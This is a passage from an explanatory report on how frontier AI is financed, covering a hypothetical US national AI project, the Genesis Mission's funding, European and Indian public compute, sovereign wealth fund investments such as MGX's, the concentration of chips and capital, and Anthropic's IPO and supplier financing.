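The result is a run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. As a check, they estimated how many chips the project would have if it took over most of the Nvidia AI hardware in the United States, including future sales. It would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, enough for a run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and 10,000 times GPT-4's training run.

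A single site for that many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply that power by giving the project priority access to electricity from new gas-fired power stations and existing plants. At Jensen Huang's price of about $55 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost around $407 billion, which is within the three-year budget of $732 billion.

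The estimate is probably optimistic. Berg and Ho assume ample political support, and they acknowledge that orders on this scale could push up the price of chips. A war over Taiwan might persuade the US government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of most advanced AI chips, which come from there. The smaller test runs that must come first also take time, however much money is available.

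The bigger problem is that private spending has overtaken what the plan would spend. TechRadar reported an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, two and a half times the Apollo share. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling existing compute in one organisation would bring forward progress in scaling by about a year, even without extra money. Pooling would now account for much more of the benefit of a national project, but it would require legal powers over companies, which a research budget does not provide.

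### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*, the order set no budget.

The programme aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by using AI for science. The DOE is linking its laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI tools in one platform. Researchers use these to look for new materials, design nuclear reactors or run automated experiments. Some train specialised scientific models, but the programme has no plan to build a general-purpose model that would compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

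The money has come in several rounds:

| Date | Amount | Who provides it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | DOE | A science cloud, AI models and automated laboratories |
| March 2026 | $293 million | DOE | The first research projects |
| June 2026 | $1 billion over five years | The United States and Japan, half each | Joint research |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, data and facilities |
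| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Companies and other partners | Compute, models, expertise and some cash |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 technology companies | AI tools and compute credits |
| October 2026 | $159 million | DOE | 12 larger follow-up projects |

The rows overlap, so their total isn't meaningful. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put all industry commitments at $2.5 billion in November. That is less than the July and October sums combined, so companies probably counted some pledges twice.

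The $5 billion figure needs the most care. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as commitments by many agencies, which are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as money. Some of it spans several years. Skinner (2026) reports that the NSF's part includes $400 million over four years for automated laboratories, and that the Pentagon expects to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. He also writes that the first 278 research projects will share up to $5 billion, but this looks like a mistake, because FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* traces the awards to the $293 million round. In that case, the average project would receive about $1 million, a normal amount for a research grant.

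On 8 October, the White House published companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission. AMD promised $500 million, OpenAI $200 million and Anthropic $150 million, or $850 million in all, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised another $1 billion. iXBT, a Russian technology site, left out Nvidia in its October report and gave a higher total for the other three companies: more than $1 billion, or over ten times the $100 million expected from the federal government.

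The federal side was also larger than $100 million. That figure matches what the NSF and the DOE announced for scientific instruments and automated laboratories, but on the same day the DOE also announced its $159 million for follow-up projects, and the Pentagon announced up to $350 million for quantum computing.

The companies' pledges are also worth less than the same sum in cash. They consist of credits and tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, and a laboratory can't pay researchers with those. The White House did not say how the companies valued the pledges or over how many years they will provide them. If a company values its credits at list price, $150 million of credits costs it less than $150 million to supply.

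The DOE's own computers are some of the programme's most useful resources. In October 2025 the department and AMD agreed a $1 billion partnership to build two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department also plans a system called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA Announces Initiatives to Create and Build America's AI Infrastructure*. That is a large cluster for public science, but researchers in many fields will share it.

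For 2027 the president requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office to set up AI supercomputers, while proposing to cut the department's main science office by 13%, as FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reported in April. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over four days. Gil told FedScoop that the programme was "limited by funding". Even if agencies spent the entire $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 2% of an Apollo-sized effort.

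### Public compute in Europe and India

The EU has chosen to subsidise data centres. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced plans to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Companies and researchers would use them to train large models. Private investors would provide most of the money. The EU would cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries would contribute at least as much. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals for 60 sites.

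At $55 billion per gigawatt, however, €20 billion would pay for only about 0.4 gigawatts across all the sites, less than a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI agreed to rent from Oracle. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. They concluded that EU strategies had become more ambitious but did not yet match the pace and scale of global competition. The gigafactories could help European companies follow the frontier more closely.

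India spends far less and owns almost none of the hardware. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the state pays part of the bill when approved start-ups and researchers rent them. The programme had more than 38,000 chips available by late 2025, often for less than a dollar an hour each. Several start-ups, including Sarvam AI, are using them to train models for Indian languages. India can therefore support many small developers without building a data centre, but because the chips are spread among them, none gets enough compute to train a frontier model.

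## What can sovereign wealth funds pay for, and what have they bought?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund takes in enough new money each year to pay for a frontier AI research programme without selling anything. In 2025 it received 327 billion kroner from the Norwegian government and another 443 billion in dividends, interest and other income, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). The total is about $82 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026, while a programme on Anthropic's scale needs about $47 billion a year for compute. But what a sovereign fund can pay for depends on its purpose as well as its size, and the Norwegian fund's mandate doesn't allow it to build AI. It can buy shares in an unlisted developer only once the developer's board has said it intends to list.

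### Savings, stabilisation and strategic funds

Oil and gas revenue built most of the largest funds, including Norway's and those of the Gulf states. China's and Singapore's grew mainly from currency reserves, budget surpluses and state-owned companies. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), a yearly study from Spain, lists less common sources in Europe, such as postal savings, EU recovery money and the sale of citizenship. European funds outside Norway have no steady income comparable to oil, so they are mostly small.

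A savings fund turns temporary income into lasting wealth. It can wait decades for a return, so it can hold shares through a crash. A stabilisation fund covers the government's bills when revenue falls, so it needs assets it can sell quickly. Chile's holds about $4.7 billion, and putting much of that into a private AI company would defeat its purpose. A strategic fund invests in industries the government wants to develop. It can take large, risky stakes that are hard to sell, which makes it the best suited of the three to invest in AI developers.

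Many funds mix these purposes, and some have changed over time. Roll (2026) explains in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, a study for the German research institute SWP, that until the 1990s the Gulf states put their surpluses mainly into safe bonds, especially US government debt. When oil prices rose sharply between 2002 and 2008, the funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar began buying large stakes in companies. Saudi Arabia followed in 2015, when it gave its then little-known Public Investment Fund (PIF) much more money. Kuwait's fund still invests much as it did before.

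### How much the largest funds hold

IE University counted 109 sovereign wealth funds with $15.1 trillion in assets in April 2026. The table gives its figures for the largest funds, excluding central bank reserves, and compares them with the cost of one frontier research programme. The last column shows the total value of the deals each fund joined between July 2024 and December 2025, including other investors' money.

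| Fund | Assets | Share of assets that $47 billion a year would take | Value of deals joined in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Pension Fund Global (Norway) | $2.1 trillion | 2.2% | $23 billion |
| China Investment Corporation | $1.57 trillion | 3.0% | $5 billion at most |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | $1.19 trillion (estimate) | 4.0% | $56 billion |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | $1.0 trillion (estimate) | 4.7% | $5 billion at most |
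| GIC (Singapore) | $936 billion (estimate) | 5.0% | $106 billion |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | $913 billion | 5.1% | $80 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | $580 billion (estimate) | 8.1% | $77 billion |
| Investment Corporation of Dubai | $429 billion | 11.0% | $5 billion at most |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | $385 billion | 12.2% | $50 billion |
| Temasek (Singapore) | $323 billion | 14.6% | $41 billion |

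The four estimates are for funds that publish no official total. The other figures aren't fully comparable either. Norway's fund holds shares and bonds that it could sell within weeks or months, whereas the totals for the Dubai fund, Mubadala and Temasek include whole operating companies, which take much longer to sell.

Commitments at home also limit what a fund can spend on AI abroad. Roll reports that the Saudi fund had about 76% of its assets in Saudi Arabia in 2023. If that share has not changed, the fund has roughly $220 billion elsewhere, and spending $47 billion a year would use up more than a fifth of it in the first year.

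### Norway's fund owns a little of almost everything

Norway's finance ministry pays oil revenue into the fund when the state earns more from oil than its budget uses, and takes money out when it earns less. The central bank invests the entire fund abroad, in listed shares, bonds, property and renewable energy. Since 1996 the government has paid in about 6.3 trillion kroner and the investments have earned 15.2 trillion, so most of the fund's wealth now comes from returns.

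The ministry sets a benchmark index and limits how far the managers may depart from it, so they buy small stakes in many companies. In autumn 2026 the fund held shares in about 7,100 companies and owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). Its stake in Nvidia was worth $65.4 billion.

This makes Norway one of the largest state investors in AI by value, but the fund pays for little AI development. When it buys Nvidia shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller. Nvidia benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money or pay staff in shares. A fund that buys new shares directly from an AI developer gives the developer cash for chips and salaries.

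Norway's fund could not invest in Anthropic until the company's board said it intended to list. Now that the shares trade publicly, the fund can buy them like any others, but under its mandate any stake would probably be one small holding among thousands.

### What the IE University study counted

IE University also counted sovereign funds' direct deals, using company databases and the funds' own announcements. It found 391 investments between July 2024 and December 2025. Some funds joined the same deals, so there were 359 separate deals, worth $404 billion in total. Thirty of these were in AI, worth $118.5 billion, or 29% of the total value.

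| What the AI deals paid for | Value of the whole deals |
|---|---|
| AI developers and the data company Databricks | $56 billion |
| Data centres | $43 billion |
| HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company | $10 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | $7 billion |
| Chips, robots and other technology | $2.5 billion |

The main problem is that these values usually cover the whole deal, since funds rarely disclose their own share. The largest deal in the study was the $55 billion purchase of the games company Electronic Arts, toward which the Saudi fund reportedly paid about $20 billion. The study also counts all of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025, although GIC and QIA provided only part of it.

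The study puts the total for AI developers at $56 billion, but the deals it names in that group add up to about $48 billion. Of that, $14 billion went to Databricks, which mainly helps businesses use AI with their own data. Another $6.6 billion was for OpenAI shares, in an October 2025 sale that paid employees and brought the company no cash.

The study's list of MGX's investments also omits some deals. One is the 2025 funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. MGX made a major investment in that round, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's board meeting* (2025), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Another is the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, which MGX and its partners announced in October 2025.

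The data company Global SWF has a figure that is probably closer to what state investors spent themselves. It found that they put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Mubadala accounted for $12.9 billion of that. The total is slightly less than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic alone has to pay under its contracts in the year from October 2026.

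Sovereign funds take part in most of the largest AI funding rounds. IE University argues that these rounds no longer close without sovereign money, but the funds' participation doesn't show that the rounds would have failed without them. Sovereign funds tend to invest once a company is already valuable. Of the 1,171 start-up investments from 2020 to 2025 that its study examined, 220 were in companies now worth more than $1 billion, and the fund invested before the company reached that value in only 35 of those cases. A large fund is more likely to help a leading developer grow than to finance an unknown one.

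### How MGX became an owner of three rival developers

Abu Dhabi's government council for AI set up MGX in March 2024 to invest in AI and other advanced technology. Its founding partners were Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

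MGX started buying into leading AI developers within months. The amounts below are for whole funding rounds unless the table says otherwise:

| Date | Investment | Amount | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Took part |
| November 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Took part |
| January 2025 | Stargate | $7 billion from MGX | One of the founding investors |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Took part |
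| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-led the round |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-led the round |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Took part |

The four rounds of 2026 raised a total of $237 billion. MGX does not say how much it provided, but its entire $49 billion fund would have covered only about a fifth of that.

MGX finished raising that fund in mid-2026, with a target of $45 billion. Much of the money came from outside investors, including other sovereign funds in the region and foreign pension funds, which is unusual because Gulf state funds normally invest their own governments' money. MGX plans to spend about $10 billion a year and eventually to manage more than $100 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. Spending $10 billion a year would cover about a fifth of one frontier developer's research compute, but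 MGX divides its spending among several companies.

MGX also invests in data centres. It bought Aligned Data Centers with the American investment firm BlackRock and other partners, and they have since committed another $5 billion to expand it. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX is working with the developer Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance on up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and that Mistral will have priority access to it. At Nvidia's price of about $55 billion per gigawatt, all 3 gigawatts would cost $165 billion, more than three times the size of MGX's fund. The partners will therefore need to borrow or find other investors to build it all.

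Anthropic's shares began trading at $83 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17. MGX, which had bought more shares in the listing, then reported a gain of about $20 billion on its whole stake. Much of that gain probably came from the shares it bought in or before February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By May they valued it at $965 billion.

The $20 billion is a gain on paper. Anthropic's share price fell by about 8.5% the next day, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), which would have cut the value of the stake by at least $1.7 billion. MGX can spend the gain on other AI projects only if it sells shares or borrows against them. In October, its board discussed selling some holdings to return money to investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). If MGX bought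 Anthropic shares through its new fund, part of the profit belongs to the fund's outside investors.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Singapore

Saudi Arabia concentrates more on building AI at home. In May 2025 PIF launched HUMAIN, which is developing data centres and an Arabic language model. Ma's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* reports that HUMAIN plans to use 600,000 Nvidia chips. HUMAIN has also bought a stake in xAI and announced partnerships worth about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and AMD, though the partners may not spend the full sums.

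Qatar's fund has made more AI investments than any other in the IE University study. It has backed Anthropic, xAI and Databricks, and in December 2025 it agreed a $20 billion data-centre venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Kuwait's fund has been more cautious. Its main AI commitment is to a partnership led by BlackRock and Microsoft that hopes to invest up to $100 billion in data centres and power.

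Singapore has two large state investors, GIC and Temasek. GIC invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and co-led its $30 billion round the following February (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). GIC also invested in a $15 billion venture to build data centres in the United States. Temasek usually makes smaller investments in younger companies. The typical deal it joined was worth $170 million, compared with $4 billion for MGX.

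Most of this money goes to the United States, because most of the leading developers are there. American companies accounted for 55% of the value of all deals in the IE University study, and sovereign funds did not take part in any very large Chinese funding rounds.

### Are the funds seeking profit or political influence?

Roll finds that the same people often manage the Gulf funds and direct government policy in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, which is evidence that the funds have a political purpose. He argues that the funds rarely act as direct tools of foreign policy, but that their investments in arms, media, sport and technology give their governments more influence. In 2024, for example, Abu Dhabi's fund ADQ agreed a $35 billion investment package with Egypt, which made ADQ one of Egypt's largest foreign investors.

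Some of the American deals also bring the funds close to people in power. When the US government pressed TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the app's American business, MGX was one of the investors in the new company. PIF bought Electronic Arts with a firm run by Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. Neither deal proves that the fund wanted political favours. Electronic Arts, for instance, fits PIF's long-standing plan to build a games business.

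There is also good evidence that some funds invest passively. Norway's fund spreads its money so widely that it can't easily steer individual companies, although it votes at thousands of shareholder meetings. Roll describes ADIA as fairly passive, even though it belongs to the same emirate as MGX and Mubadala. Judging a fund only by the country that owns it is therefore a mistake.

MGX's stakes in three competing AI developers fit both views. An investor who expects AI to be profitable but doesn't know which company will win would buy shares in all of them. So would a government that wanted good relations with whichever company wins. MGX's influence over these companies also depends on the voting rights its shares carry.

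If MGX's investments give Abu Dhabi influence, it will probably show up first in where companies build data centres. G42, which helped found MGX, is working with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and others on a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI. The project and the investment clearly serve the same national plan, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to one in return for the other.

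A fund's investments can also give the host country influence over the fund. MGX plans to invest up to 80% of its portfolio in the United States, whose government could restrict or freeze those assets in a dispute. Anthropic at first refused money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, as Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports, but later changed its mind. Its objections evidently mattered less as it needed more capital.

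### Foreign-investment screening and the Santiago Principles

Governments can block foreign investments that they think threaten national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews such deals, and the president can stop them. CFIUS looks at takeovers and also smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor would get a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. In the EU, each member state makes its own decision, though the European Commission can give an opinion.

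Britain requires investors to notify the government before they buy more than 25% of a company that develops certain kinds of AI. It can also review smaller stakes that give the investor influence. At Anthropic's May valuation, a 25% stake would have cost $241 billion, and MGX's entire fund would have bought only about 5%. A rule based on ownership share would therefore miss almost any realistic investment in the largest developers. The American test is more useful here because it also depends on what access the investor gets.

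Roll wants European governments to screen Gulf investments carefully, partly because sensitive technology could reach China or Russia, or help the Gulf monarchies monitor their own citizens. He warns that screening is difficult when a fund invests through private equity firms or a chain of other companies. MGX adds another difficulty. Some of its money comes from foreign pension funds, but people close to the Emirati government decide how to invest it, so screeners have to look at who makes the decisions as well as whose money it is.

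The Santiago Principles are 24 voluntary rules for how sovereign wealth funds conduct themselves. Under them, each fund should publish its purpose, its sources of money and how it makes decisions. It should also invest on financial grounds and disclose any other aims. Nobody enforces the rules, and funds assess their own compliance.

Only 44 of the 109 funds in IE University's ranking belong to the forum that promotes the principles, and membership is a poor indicator of openness. Norway's fund publishes every investment it holds without being a member, while ADIA is a member and does not publish its total assets. The principles do not forbid strategic investing, so a fund like MGX could follow them while openly pursuing Abu Dhabi's AI plans. A fund that follows them should also explain how its managers stay independent of the government that owns it, which would be hard for MGX to do convincingly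 with the national security adviser as its chairman.

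## How concentrated is private AI capital?

Private AI capital is concentrated whether measured by capital spending, chip ownership or fundraising, but not always in the same companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, eleven times the $66 billion that the world's state investors put into AI and digitalisation in 2025. These four companies and Oracle together own most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips, but they raised almost half of the money that investors put into AI companies in the first nine months of 2026.

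### Spending on data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts that the four companies gave with their third-quarter results in October. The shares below use the midpoint of each range.

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Share of the four | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 30.1% | 908 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 27.4% | 751 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 23.3% | 542 |
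| Meta | $135–145 billion | 19.2% | 368 |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 100% | 2,569 |

The last column adds up to the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. The index would be 10,000 if one company did all the spending and close to zero if thousands of companies spent equal amounts. Here it is 2,569, which shows only that these four companies spend similar amounts, because four equal shares would produce 2,500, the lowest possible score for four companies. Any four companies would therefore exceed 1,800, the level above which American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated.

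SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together. Adding these five companies, with the Chinese total split equally, lowers the index to about 1,740. The original four American companies would still account for 79% of the nine companies' spending, a share that is easier to interpret than the index. Including Oracle and the specialised cloud companies would lower the index further.

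The index is also a poor guide to which company leads. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery vans, and its cloud business accounted for about 65% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. If that share holds for the year, Amazon's cloud spending would be about $143 billion. Counting only that amount would put Amazon third, barely ahead of Meta, but the index for the four companies would hardly change, at 2,555.

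Capital expenditure also leaves out data centres that a company uses but doesn't buy. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are providing about $33 billion of that, and Meta will start paying rent on the projects in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases, slightly more than Anthropic's total commitments. It has also committed $152 billion to leases that have not started and similar obligations. Much of that money will appear in spending figures only in later years, if at all.

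Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. That would be more than Amazon is spending now, so the ranking could change quickly if SpaceX can raise the money.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

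Chip ownership is a better measure of concentration in AI because it leaves out warehouses and counts chips bought in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated who owned the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimated how much computing power five frontier developers used on the same date. Both use H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

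| | Owned, in H100 equivalents | Share of world total | Used by its frontier developer (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5) |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6) |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | – |
| All Chinese companies | 1 million | Just over 5% | No estimate |
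| OpenAI | Hardly any | – | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | Hardly any | – | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7) |
| SpaceXAI | Most of what it uses | About 3% | 0.6 million (0.6–0.7) |

Some of these percentages are calculated from a world total of 20 million, which is derived from Google's share. Smaller cloud companies and other buyers own most of the rest. If none of them owns more than Oracle, the Herfindahl index for chips is between about 1,240 and 1,380. This is roughly half the index for the four companies' capital expenditure, mainly because the chip index covers the whole world.

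Epoch AI found that the five large American owners held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from 60%, so the level is uncertain by several percentage points, but both versions show it rising. Nvidia has said its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Google's total is also uncertain because most of it consists of chips that Google designed itself, whose combined power could be between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100 equivalents.

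These estimates also go out of date quickly. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity at the end of 2026 will have been added after the date of the ownership estimates.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Google rents chips to Anthropic and uses others for search and advertising, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used about a third of what Google owned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. But the developers' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world's grew about 3.3-fold.

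Epoch AI has also used customs records and production data to estimate which countries received the chips, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports the results. The United States received about 72% of the computing power supplied from 2022 to June 2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were slower on average. American companies also build data centres abroad, so a country's share of deliveries can differ from its companies' share of ownership.

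The figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, 100,000 chips would add only half a percentage point. Foreign rentals could matter more, but nobody has a good count of them. Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

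### Money raised by AI companies

Investors put $495.5 billion into AI companies in the first three quarters of 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. The figures come from the data company CB Insights, as reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, which together made up 46% of AI investment and about a third of venture investment across all industries. The number of AI deals fell by 21%, to about 8,200.

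A few very large rounds can change these shares a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic took 55% of AI investment in the first half of the year but only about 10% in the third quarter, when Anthropic raised nothing and OpenAI's $10 billion round was the largest. The third quarter was still hard for small companies. Across all industries, 27 companies received about a third of the money, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

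Data companies report different totals because they define a venture deal differently. For the third quarter, CB Insights counted $187.2 billion across all industries and Crunchbase counted $159 billion. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's share could therefore be several percentage points above or below 46%, but it would be very large by any of these counts.

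The biggest omission from the funding figures is what large companies spend on their own AI. Google DeepMind doesn't need a funding round because Google pays for it. A country whose developers all belonged to profitable companies would seem to have almost no private AI funding. The totals also exclude loans and money that companies raise on the stock market. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its public offering, nearly as much as in all its private funding rounds of 2026 combined.

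OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). That brings its total for the year to about $143 billion. Anthropic's total, including its stock-market listing, is about $213 billion. Adding these sums to the $730 billion of capital expenditure would count some of the money twice, because both developers rent their chips.

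### How Anthropic financed its listing

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO) and in a private sale to seven technology companies, both of which closed on 20 November 2026. The share price comes from Anthropic (2026) and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

| Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| New shares in the original public offering | $79.4 billion |
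| Extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion |
| Total for Anthropic, before fees | $117.6 billion |
| Existing shares that the co-founders sold | $2.0 billion |

The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, including the co-founders' shares, and the two sales together raised $119.5 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. That would cover the $70.7 billion its contracts require it to pay over twelve months, even if it earned no revenue.

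Existing owners gave up only about 8% of the company in the sale, because investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that employees and others may still receive. The sale raised more than half as much as the US federal government budgets for research in a year.

Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the privately sold shares, and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron paid $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million. These shares generally carry no voting rights.

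Nearly half of the $26 billion was money that Google and AMD had already promised Anthropic. Zinner explains that Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and its purchase reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD chips, and its purchase used up half of that. The two purchases gave Anthropic $12.5 billion in cash but reduced its possible future funding by the same amount, so the seven companies' additional support came to $13.5 billion.

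### When a supplier invests in its customer

At least five of the seven companies sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. In supplier financing, a company invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys the company's products. Google's purchase shows how money can move between supplier and customer.

1. Google pays $10 billion for about 120 million Anthropic shares, less than 1% of the company.
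2. Anthropic adds the cash to the rest of its money.
3. Anthropic pays Google for computing capacity. Its contract requires at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, or about $17 billion a year if the payments are even. Google's $10 billion would cover about seven months of that.
4. Google records the payments as revenue and can spend them on more data centres.

Suppose Google buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, which spends the money on Google computing that costs $7 billion to supply. Google reports $10 billion in revenue and $3 billion in profit from the service. The payments have returned its original investment, but it has spent $7 billion on chips, buildings and power, and it still owns the shares. If the shares later lose four-fifths of their value, they will be worth $2 billion, and Google will have lost $5 billion overall.

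Critics think supplier financing can hide weak demand. Sales normally show that customers are willing to spend their own money on a product, but they may not show this when the supplier provides the money. Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new network companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. When many of those customers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the future orders.

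AI suppliers could also lose money in several ways at once. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent and now owns some of its shares. Amazon and Google own much larger stakes, worth about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. If demand for Claude collapsed, both would lose a major cloud customer just as their Anthropic shares fell in value.

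This can be seen as ordinary vendor finance, which is common in other industries. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier may also judge a customer better than a bank can, because it sees how much the customer orders. An AI developer has to reserve computing capacity long before its own customers pay for it, so suppliers have a good reason to share the cost.

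Anthropic's figures mostly support this view. Outside investors bought about three and a half times as much stock as the seven technology companies did, at the same price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reports that orders for the public offering were nearly seven times the number of shares available. Real demand was lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect a popular sale, but Anthropic could probably have sold the suppliers' shares to others. It also had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The suppliers' $26 billion is about 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend over the life of its contracts.

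Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from other companies, however, and some of those may be spending investors' money as well. Supplier financing would be more worrying for a developer that had few paying customers or could raise money only from its suppliers. It also favours companies that suppliers already expect to succeed. Google and Nvidia help pay for Anthropic's chips, while a newcomer building a rival model has to persuade investors to pay for its chips.

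### The growing role of debt

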